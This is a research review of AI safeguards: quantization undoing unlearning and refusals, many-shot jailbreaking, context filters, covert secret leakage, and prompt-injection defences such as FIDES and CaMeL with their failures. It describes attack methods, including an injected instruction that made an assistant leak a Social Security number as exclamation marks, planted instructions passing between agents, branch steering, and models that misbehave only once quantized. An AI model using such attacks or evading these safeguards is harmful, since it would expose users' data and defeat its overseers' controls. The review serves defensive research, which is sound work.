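Zhang and colleagues then made these models unlearn the novels, or some of the news articles, and rounded the resulting models' weights. They used two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's error on the unwanted text, while negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as an example of what not to write. They ran each method alone and with each of two ways of protecting the model's other knowledge.

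At full precision, the models with protection kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. Rounding to 4 bits raised that to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits changed it little. The effect is clear in one version of gradient ascent, which protects other knowledge by keeping the model's predictions on other text close to what they were before.

| Score for continuing passages from the novels | Full precision | 4-bit |
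|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Model that never trained on the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Model after unlearning | 13.0 | 75.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model looks just like a model never trained on the novels, but at 4 bits it reproduces them almost as well as the original model does at that precision. The model never trained on the novels doesn't improve at 4 bits, so rounding isn't simply making the test easier.

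GPTQ and AWQ, which round more carefully, gave nearly the same results on the news articles. The effect of gradient ascent without any protection persisted after rounding, but only because the method had reduced every score to zero, including the scores for knowledge the model should have kept.

Unlearning methods usually make very small changes to the weights, to avoid damaging the model's other capabilities. The learning rate in these experiments was 0.00001, compared with 0.0001 or more in ordinary training. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) reports an average change of 0.00003 per weight in a similar unlearned model. When the same spacing was used for the whole model, adjacent 4-bit values were 0.268 apart. More than 99.9% of the weights therefore rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning, so the rounded unlearned model was almost the same as the rounded original.

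That is probably the right explanation, but it leaves out something. In Mishra and Mehreen's measurements, about 99% of the weights also had the same value at 8 bits, and 8-bit models usually keep their forgetting. The remaining 1% must therefore do most of the work. In a row of 4,096 weights, 1% is about 40 jumps, which together may give a reasonable copy of the original adjustment. At 4 bits, there would be only two or three much larger jumps. (Practical quantizers use a separate step for each small block of weights, so the true numbers of jumps are probably higher.)

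Recovery by rounding is unusually clear evidence that unlearning failed. Rounding to the nearest step is a fixed calculation on the weights. If U(θ) stands for the unlearned weights and Y for the forgotten text, the data-processing inequality gives

I(Q(U(θ));Y) ≤ I(U(θ);Y)

Rounding uses no training data, so it can't add information about the text. Any of the text that the rounded model reproduces must still have been in the weights after unlearning. A fine-tuning attack, by contrast, might have taught the model the answers again. But even if the rounded model doesn't reproduce the text, the information may still be there.

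### How common is the effect?

Later results vary a lot, and the effect seems weakest for the knowledge that matters most for safety. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, 4-bit rounding raised an NPO model's score on questions about forgotten books from 2.1 to 30.3. But on hazardous-knowledge questions, where guessing would give 25%, NPO models scored 28% at every precision. Models unlearned with RMU, which disturbs activations on hazardous prompts, went from 27% to 26%.

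Results differ even for the same books and the same unlearning method. In *Unlearning Under the Microscope*, rounding lowered an RMU model's score on the forgotten books from 24.4 to 8.2, but it also cut the score for useful knowledge by more than half. Zhang and colleagues found that rounding raised their RMU model's score for reciting the books from 14.2 to 50.5. It also raised the model's score on the knowledge it should have kept from zero to 41.8. So rounding seems to have partly repaired a broken model, bringing back the forgotten text along with the useful knowledge.

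Abitante and colleagues repeated several of the original tests using their own settings and saw almost no recovery. Their version of the gradient-ascent model in the last table couldn't recite the novels at all, before or after rounding.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, provide evidence from a larger set of models. They applied eight unlearning methods with many different settings to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which gave them 150 unlearned versions. To see how much 4-bit rounding changed a measurement m to a new value m′, they calculated

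stability = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

This stability score equals 1 if rounding changes nothing. Lee and colleagues count falls as well as rises because rounding can make a model write badly, which may look like deeper forgetting on a test. Average stability was above 0.9 on 13 of their 20 measures, whereas Zhang and colleagues' jump from 13.0 to 75.6 would score only 0.29. Lee and colleagues excluded models that had lost too much general ability or hadn't appeared to forget, so their averages describe fairly successful cases of unlearning.

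4-bit rounding sometimes undoes unlearning almost completely, but often does very little. The best guess is that the effect depends on how far the unlearning method moved the weights, but nobody has varied that distance alone across all these settings. A few steps of fine-tuning look like a much better attack than rounding for someone who wants hazardous biology from an unlearned model. Rounding still matters because an ordinary user can undo unlearning by accident when compressing a model to fit on a laptop.

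### Making unlearning survive rounding

One possible repair is to change the weights more. Zhang and colleagues did this with a method called SURE, which raised the learning rate tenfold and updated only the parts of the network most involved in producing the unwanted text. For the gradient-ascent model in the table, SURE cut the 4-bit recitation score from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also cut the score for useful knowledge from 51.3 to 35.5. When they combined SURE with a different way of protecting other knowledge, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35 to almost zero.

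Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, try to make the forgetting less delicate. Their idea is that unlearning often works only within a narrow range of weights, and rounding knocks the model out of it. If rounding changes the weights W by a small amount e, then the training loss L becomes approximately

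L(W + e) ≈ L(W) + gᵀe + ½ eᵀHe

where g is the slope of the loss and H its curvature. If both are small, rounding does little. The method finds weights where the loss for forgetting curves sharply compared with the loss for keeping other knowledge, and simulates rounding on them during unlearning. It also updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. The table shows the results for one method on the news articles, with all models at 4 bits.

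| Model at 4 bits | Recites forgotten articles | Answers questions about them | Answers questions about other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, no repair | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| With SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| With Wang and colleagues' method | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Never trained on the forgotten articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Both repairs bring forgetting close to the level of a model never trained on the articles. Wang and colleagues' method keeps more useful knowledge than SURE, but its score of 38.9 is still well below that model's 46.5.

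Abitante and colleagues use low-rank updates, freezing the original weights and training two thin matrices whose product is added to them. This allows a much higher learning rate. They merge the product into the weights before rounding. On the Harry Potter novels, their best combination scored zero on questions about the books at both precisions, and kept more useful knowledge at 4 bits than ordinary unlearning did (50.3 compared with 44.1). On the news articles, the same combination removed hardly any knowledge even before rounding. In their tests, rounding brought back almost none of the knowledge removed by ordinary unlearning, so we can't tell whether low-rank updates prevent this recovery.

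Mishra and Mehreen's own repair requires the model's output scores on forgotten examples to differ from the original scores by at least a set amount. Thousands of tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the output, so this requirement doesn't necessarily force the weights across rounding boundaries, as they argue it does. Their results don't show a clear benefit either. At 4 bits, the recitation score was 24.4 without the repair and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, depending on the settings.

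Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, include rounding in the unlearning objective. They tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model forget 400 questions and answers about fictitious authors. With plain gradient ascent, accuracy on those questions was 2.8% at full precision and 26.2% after simulated 4-bit rounding. With their method, it was about 4% at both precisions, but accuracy on the questions the model was supposed to still answer fell from 52.1% to 4.5%.

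Khan and Sohel give this model a "durability certificate", which depends only on the forgotten questions, so a model that has lost nearly everything passes easily. A weaker setting kept more useful knowledge (31.7% accuracy), but the model still answered 27.5% of the forgotten questions at full precision.

Their simulation may not be good evidence about ordinary quantization, because it rounds the adapters, the small trainable matrices they add to the model. When they merged the adapters into the model and used a standard 4-bit format, the forgotten answers didn't come back. The simulated 8-bit results are even odder, because every method scored exactly zero. One of the models had forgotten almost nothing and scored 64% at full precision and 61% at 4 bits, so its zero at 8 bits looks more like a fault in the simulation than forgetting.

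### Unlearning that rounding barely affects

Some methods hold up better after rounding because they don't spread tiny changes over the whole network. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) make large changes to one matrix in each of a few layers, redirecting the activations for forgotten questions towards those for questions the model already declines to answer. They measured how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 4-bit rounding, the overlap rose from 0.007 to 0.167 for Llama 2, stayed at 0.060 for Gemma and fell from 0.012 to zero for Qwen2.

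*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) goes further by leaving the weights unchanged. Its method redirects activations while the model runs and calculates the redirection from the rounded model, so there is no weight update for rounding to erase. In five of six settings, the method's average scores at 4 and 8 bits were within 0.01 of each other. In a separate test on hazardous cybersecurity questions, it lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, while the model's general knowledge score fell by less than one percentage point.

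This works well for a company that runs the model on its own servers. But the knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the redirection. Surviving quantization is therefore a poor test of whether a method has removed anything.

### Refusals and other safeguards

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights after the main training, so rounding could weaken refusals just as it weakens unlearning. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this in one experiment, where they trained a model to say it didn't know the answer to questions about certain famous people, and then rounded its weights to 4 bits. Lower scores mean that the model reveals less.

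| Type of question | Original model | After refusal training | Refusal training, then 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4 | 25.7 | 47.3 |
| Adversarial | 77.7 | 34.2 | 66.9 |

Rounding, a routine compression step, undid about 40% of the effect on ordinary questions and 75% on questions designed to get round the refusals. The refusals in commercial models may well survive rounding better, because developers train them on far more than a list of celebrities. Shen and colleagues' results fit this. LUNAR relies on the refusals already built into three chat models, and most of its effect survived rounding.

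Other safeguards also respond differently to rounding. On the test of truthfulness, 4-bit rounding changed the scores of Zhang and colleagues' four protected Harry Potter models by less than 2.5 points, though it lowered their RMU model's score by 4.2. It weakened privacy much more. A common privacy attack uses how well a model predicts a text to infer whether the text was in its training data. For three of the four protected news models, 4-bit rounding returned the privacy score to exactly what it was before unlearning.

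A developer could try to preserve refusals by simulating rounding during safety training, or by repeating some of that training on the rounded model. The unlearning repairs suggest that a rounded model could refuse every harmful request by refusing nearly everything, just as Khan and Sohel's model forgot nearly everything. The developer therefore also has to count refusals of harmless requests. Khan and Sohel are right that an audit at 16 bits reveals little about a product that runs at 4, so testers need to check the version people will use.

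An attacker can also exploit the difference by publishing a model that behaves safely at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantizes it.

Low precision doesn't stop people from tampering with a model, either. Khan and Sohel fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter model while its main weights were stored at 4 bits, on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. If anything, quantization helps attackers by making large models cheaper to run and modify.

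### Quantized networks and adversarial inputs

Rounding only a network's weights can't make it resist adversarial examples by wiping out small changes to the input, as some claim quantization does. The weights are fixed while the network runs, so its output still responds smoothly to the input and an attacker can use the gradient as usual.

Rounding the activations is different because it flattens the slopes that gradient attacks follow. Athalye and colleagues found the same gradient obfuscation in defences that round pixels, and attackers can get past both by calculating the slopes as if the rounding weren't there. A small change that crosses a rounding boundary also becomes a full step, which later layers may amplify.

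Slopes can also vanish because a network's output scores are so far apart that it gives nearly all the probability to one answer. An attacker can divide all the scores by the same number, which makes the slopes usable again without changing any answer.

Developers who train networks with rounded activations also face missing slopes, and they commonly solve the problem the same way, by ignoring the rounding when they calculate the slopes. So anyone who knows how to train such a network already knows the main method for attacking it.

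## What does withholding context achieve?

Rounding a model's weights affects every request, but a developer can restrict the context differently for each task. The least selective way is to shorten the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. A filter can remove particular facts instead. Developers can also have one model read untrusted text and pass only a few bits about it to a second model that takes the actions.

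### A shorter window

The argument for short context windows comes from a jailbreak that relies on long prompts. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly, such as answering harmful questions, and put a new harmful question at the end. With enough examples, the model answered the new question too, because language models pick up patterns from examples in their prompts.

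The attack improved steadily as the number of examples, n, grew. The model's surprisal at the harmful answer (how improbable it found that answer) followed a power law, roughly

surprisal ≈ C × n^(−α)

where C sets the starting level and α the rate of decline. If α were 0.5, four times as many examples would halve the surprisal. A fall from 8 bits to 4 would raise the probability of the harmful answer from 1 in 256 to 1 in 16. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of law in a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

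Schaeffer, one of Anil's co-authors, reports that fine-tuning models against the attack only increased the number of examples it needed. In the formula, this raises C and leaves α unchanged. If α is 0.5, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples, which is easy in a long window. At 100 tokens per example, a 4,000-token window holds 40 examples and a million-token window holds 10,000.

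A short window would limit this attack, but it would also make an agent much less useful. An agent that works on a program for hours needs the requirements, the relevant files and the results of earlier tests in its context. Fairoze and colleagues tested personal assistants with up to 256,000 tokens of journal entries, financial records and other notes. A 4,000-token window would hold less than 2% of that. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) cites experiments in which performance on even simple tasks kept improving as researchers added examples, up to a million tokens.

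Changing the prompt before the model reads it seems to be a better defence than shortening the context window. In one case, according to Schaeffer, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% without shortening the window. A short window doesn't protect small secrets such as a diagnosis, which takes up only a few tokens.

### Removing what the task doesn't need

AirGapAgent is a filter of this kind. A separate model checks each field of the user's profile in advance and copies out the ones it considers appropriate for the task. The third party can still make false claims, such as that aliens have invaded, but only the copied fields can leak.

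Bagdasarian and colleagues also measured how often the agent shared information that the task did need with the third party. The table shows their results when the agent was under attack, for made-up users and six tasks, such as booking a restaurant.

| Model | Needed facts shared, no filter | Needed facts shared, with filter | Private facts protected, no filter | Private facts protected, with filter |
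|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 98.2% | 87.3% | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 98.7% | 81.6% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 88.9% | 31.4% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 96.4% | 89.6% | 34.8% | 90.9% |

Under attack, the unfiltered agents share almost everything the task needs, so the gap between the first two columns is a fair estimate of the percentage of needed facts that the filter dropped. It ranges from 7% to 17%. A task often needs several facts, which makes losing at least one more likely. If a booking needs five and each independently has an 89% chance of getting through the filter, all five get through only 56% of the time.

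The agent can ask the user's permission to share a missing fact. This would rescue many bookings, but it also lets a dishonest third party pass its story about aliens to the user. People would probably not believe that story, but they too can be deceived by more plausible ones.

Gemini Ultra also supplied the labels for which facts were appropriate to share, so its own scores are probably too high. Some of its labels are odd. For example, it labeled holiday preferences as appropriate to share in a job interview, on the grounds that an employer needs to plan shifts.

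The filter also needs a specific description of the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only the general area, such as "health" or "recommend", average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. For film recommendations, it fell from 95.7% to 50%. Real users often give vague instructions, so this may be a bigger problem in practice than hostile third parties.

An agent can also guess withheld facts from the ones that remain. In a harder version of the test, the filter removed the user's gender in 73% of the cases where the task didn't need it, but the agent declined to state a gender in only 39% of them. So in at least a third of these cases, it answered without having been given the user's gender. Some of those answers may have been wrong, but the agent could have guessed others from the user's email address, which often contains a first name.

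### How much personal detail do prompts need?

A filter can be wrong about what a task needs, so it would help to know the right answer. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for it by trial and error. They marked the personal details in each prompt and considered three options for each one: keep it, replace it with something vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for New York), or delete it. The goal was to

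maximise privacy, subject to usefulness ≥ γ

where γ is the lowest acceptable quality. Their search begins with the most heavily censored prompt and restores details gradually, trying more private versions first, until another model judges the answer to be as good as the original.

In real chatbot conversations, GPT-5 did not need 85.7% of the personal details, and a vaguer version was enough for another 8.6%. For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, only 19.3% of the details were unnecessary. More capable models apparently cope better with missing details, which is useful because they usually run on a company's servers, where privacy matters more. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found a similar pattern for text in general. It removed an average of 65% of the characters from prompts containing worked examples without changing the substance of the output, and larger models tolerated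 larger cuts. But that result concerns redundancy, and a prompt can lose most of its characters and still contain every private fact.

The search can't serve as a filter because it tests each censored prompt by comparing the new answer with the model's answer to the full prompt, so the model has already received everything. A practical filter has to predict what is necessary, and the models did this badly. When asked to choose in one pass, they usually shared more than the search had found necessary, often by making a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it. Some predictions removed too much and spoiled the answer.

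When other models tried to recover the hidden details from the censored text, they recovered 3–8% of those that had been deleted and 6–15% of those that had been made vaguer, depending on the data set. Those models had only the text of one message. Someone who also knew the user, or could search for them online, would do better.

### Secrets in ordinary answers

Some secrets have to stay in the context because the model needs them for its task, so developers tell it not to reveal them. Fairoze and colleagues showed that a model can obey this instruction perfectly and still leak the secret.

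Suppose a model holds a two-digit code and someone asks it for random two-digit numbers. If the model never says the code and chooses evenly among the other 99 numbers, then after 1,000 numbers the chance that any of those 99 is also missing would be below 1%, so the missing number would give away the code.

Real models don't choose evenly, so Fairoze and colleagues planted secrets in a commercial model's context, collected its answers to harmless requests, and trained small language models to work out the secrets from those answers. They then tested these decoders on new secrets. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best combination of request and decoder recovered every two-digit secret. For four-digit secrets, where a guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, it recovered 82% from Claude and 44% from Gemini. All eight models they tested had refused every direct request for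 the secret.

Stronger instructions to keep information confidential sometimes made it easier to decode. On Claude Opus 4.6, replacing a one-line instruction with a long confidentiality policy raised the decoder's accuracy per digit from 5% to 64%, where guessing would give 10%. Its accuracy on other numbers in the same context stayed at chance. This is probably because the model avoids only what it has been told to protect, and avoids it more strongly when the instruction is more emphatic.

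These figures are close to a worst case. The attacker has to know which model holds the secret and how many digits the secret has, and be able to query that model freely beforehand. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast showed no leak at four digits or more.

The evidence for ordinary prose is weaker. Fairoze and colleagues tried to detect whether a particular memory, such as a health condition, was in Claude's context when it wrote routine text. Their decoder detected 64% of the memories that were present, but also falsely detected 32% of those that were absent. When its false-alarm rate was set much lower, to match that of a judge that looks for explicit mentions, the decoder detected 14% of the memories, compared with the judge's 8%. The experiment used a single user's profile.

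An attacker who can inject instructions does far better. In another experiment, an injected message made a personal assistant encode each digit of a Social Security number as a number of exclamation marks. The attack recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude and 29 of 70 with Gemini. A shorter context would have made Claude easier to attack. After the first digit leaked, the attack obtained the rest 92% of the time with up to 16,000 tokens of context and 57% of the time with 64,000 or more. Gemini showed the opposite trend.

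None of this works on a number that never entered the context. If an assistant has to pay with a card, ordinary software can insert the card number after the model decides to pay, so the model handles only a placeholder.

### One model reads, another acts

Placeholders also defend against prompt injection, because a model can't follow instructions in a malicious email if it never sees the email's text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

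One of these, the context-minimization pattern, removes text after its first use. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the customer's message from the context. When the model writes the reply, the context contains only the query and the results. The customer's words can now influence the reply only through the query, so the protection depends on how much information the query can carry.

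The dual-model pattern uses a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools, and a privileged model that has tools but doesn't read the text. The quarantined model can store its results under placeholders, which the privileged model passes along without seeing the contents. But the right action sometimes depends on what an email says. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes this as the main weakness of strict separation, because the privileged model makes its plan before the quarantined model has read the text and so can't base the plan on what the text says.

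The compromise is to let a few bits of information through. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lets the quarantined model pass on only data of a few permitted types. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which ranks types by how much information they can hold. An answer with K possible values carries at most log₂ K bits.

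| What the reader may return | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 16 labels | 16 | 4 bits |
| A day of the year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| 200 tokens of free text, from a vocabulary of 32,000 | 32,000^200 | about 3,000 bits |

Suppose a user asks FIDES to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner, which is the privileged model, queries the quarantined model about whether any email does, and restricts the answer to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details, stores them under a placeholder and passes the placeholder to the calendar. The emails have only one bit of influence on the choice of action, which is too little to carry an instruction to forward the user's files.

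Software must enforce this limit by making any answer other than yes or no impossible. If a developer only tells the quarantined model to answer yes or no, instructions in a malicious email can cause it to write a paragraph instead. The limit also applies to each answer separately, so twenty yes-or-no questions let through up to 20 bits. Leaks can also combine in ways that are hard to predict from each one alone.

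The text that the placeholder stands for isn't limited at all. If the task is to email someone a summary of the day's calendar, an attacker can use a malicious calendar entry to rewrite the summary, and the recipient will read that summary even though the planner never does.

### What separation costs

FIDES also labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from untrusted data becomes untrusted too. Rules then block certain actions that depend on untrusted data. The next table shows how agents based on GPT-4o performed on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The percentages show how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking.

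| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The rules stop every attack, with or without FIDES. FIDES makes the agent more useful under those rules, because the planner can keep working without reading the text that would cause the rules to block it. An agent with FIDES still completes far fewer tasks than the ordinary agent, especially in banking and messaging, where over 40% of tasks require the agent to read something before deciding what to do. A better model helps, and using OpenAI's o1 raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%.

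These experiments didn't test the one-bit channel, because the researchers left out the software that enforces answer types. Few AgentDojo tasks needed it. The zero in the last row therefore comes from labels, rules and placeholders. Claims about how well yes-or-no channels withstand a determined attacker still rest largely on argument.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) gives the planner even less to read. The planner writes a complete program from the user's request before the system reads any untrusted data. The program can call a quarantined model, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

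*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in task success than earlier tests had. It tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Running every agent under CaMeL cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks, it also lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the program couldn't respond to information that came up while it was running. In some, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

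The security gain is hard to judge for the strongest models. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, since large-scale adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model. A guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's judgment is most valuable against attacks that aren't yet in any benchmark.

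Their main finding is that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't carry over from single agents to groups. In one demonstration with three agents, all running CaMeL, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both correctly treated its contents as data. But the agent in charge then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's planner read the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

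The fix is to send instructions and data separately between agents, as CaMeL does within a single agent. With this change, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models, and the success rate on professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average. Developers of such systems have to check every place where one agent's output becomes another's instructions, because a single free-text connection removes the protection that the narrow ones provide.

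### The harm one bit can do

Restricting a channel to one bit limits what an attacker can send through it, but the harm depends on what the system does with that bit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can't make the agent send out other files, but it can get itself marked as an invoice. If the accounts department trusts what it receives, one wrong answer could lead it to pay a criminal.

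They also describe a shop's chatbot with a classifier that decides whether each message is about furniture. It labels the whole message at once, so an attacker can add a question about sofas to an unrelated request and get both past the classifier.

AgentDojo has a banking task in which the agent must change the user's password if a recent transaction looks suspicious, so a single bit decides whether the password changes. In one FIDES test, the planner flagged a payment as suspicious because it was large, and changed the password without reading the payment's description. This broke no rule, because FIDES treated the amounts as trusted.

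CaMeL has the same weakness, because its programs can contain branches. Untrusted data can't add a new step, but it can determine which existing branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A fake button can lead the model that reads the screen to choose a dangerous path that is already part of the plan.

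One bit of influence does less damage if every branch is safe. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes deciding in advance which websites each branch may contact and which settings it may use, and provides 101 test tasks for such attacks. Similarly, developers might let the invoice agent forward files but never approve a payment. They have to work out these limits for each action, and counting bits doesn't help them do that.

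### What stays in the weights and on the web

Withholding context doesn't remove knowledge from the weights, so it doesn't stop the model from explaining how to grow a dangerous microbe to someone who asks. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also give the model whatever context they like.

A model with search tools can also look up what the filter removed. If the filter deletes a user's name but leaves their employer and job title, one search may recover the name. The medical agents that fetched patient identifiers they didn't need show that models sometimes retrieve identifying information unprompted. AirGapAgent's filter runs once, on a list of 26 fields, before the conversation starts. An agent that can open a mailbox receives new text throughout the task, so a filter would also have to check every search result and file.

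FIDES blocks direct flows of secret data but not indirect ones, such as what an agent's choice of tools reveals. If an agent opens the calendar only when an email requests a meeting, anyone who can see which tools it uses learns whether there was a request. Blocking these flows too would stop the agent from using almost any outside tool once it had read something secret, which the FIDES paper considers too restrictive to be practical.

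## Does keeping information out of training hold up better?

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, but fine-tuning can often bring it back, and sometimes rounding the weights is enough. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning the hazardous material in the first place, so that an attacker has to teach the model that material from scratch. In most experiments so far, this has taken attackers several times as much effort as undoing unlearning, but still not much.

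### Removing documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to hazardous biology. To build the filter, they had a larger language model read about 15,000 research papers on the subject and list technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. The strictest version discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. A less strict version used a small classifier to restore the harmless ones. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

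They tested the models on questions from WMDP, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. In the third column, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would give 25% in both biology columns.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
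| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but still scored 10 points above guessing when they were shown, which could be real knowledge or skill at spotting likely answers. The unfiltered model didn't know much biology either. The researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full test, whereas the Llama model that Che and colleagues attacked scored 70%.

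O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers related to hazardous biology, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

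The ten-thousand-step attack was long compared with earlier ones, but it used only 0.055% as many tokens as the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50, and that anyone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for under $100. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the data may be harder, since WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, though that figure includes test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need.

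The filtered models could still use hazardous text in a prompt, and they answered questions about a relevant paper well when the researchers supplied its abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model may add little. They also suggest that a company could make use of this weakness by giving trusted researchers a filtered model along with a database of the withheld material.

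### Removing single tokens

A document filter may have to discard a whole article about farming because of one paragraph about disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, these tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaced them.

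At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the model trained with placeholders, and about 1/30 to match the model trained with document filtering. Both gaps widened as the models grew. The models trained on token-filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. They did slightly worse at biology, but no worse in other subjects.

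Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, and the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many. Document filtering was therefore only slightly better than unlearning here, although it did far better than circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*. The difference may be partly because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford set their filters to balance missed medical text against wrongly removed text.

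Text that the filter misses matters a lot. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also made the models worse at other subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

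### Weights that a developer can delete

Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, designed selective gradient masking to tolerate labelling errors. The method reserves a small share of the weights in every layer for the hazardous subject. Text labelled hazardous changes only these weights. When the model trains on text labelled harmless, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

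The method works because unlabelled hazardous text still mostly changes the reserved weights, which already handle that subject. The researchers tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million tokens.

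They also removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to restore that knowledge.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

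The original training text contained roughly 137 million biology tokens, so relearning took about two-thirds as much biology as learning it the first time.

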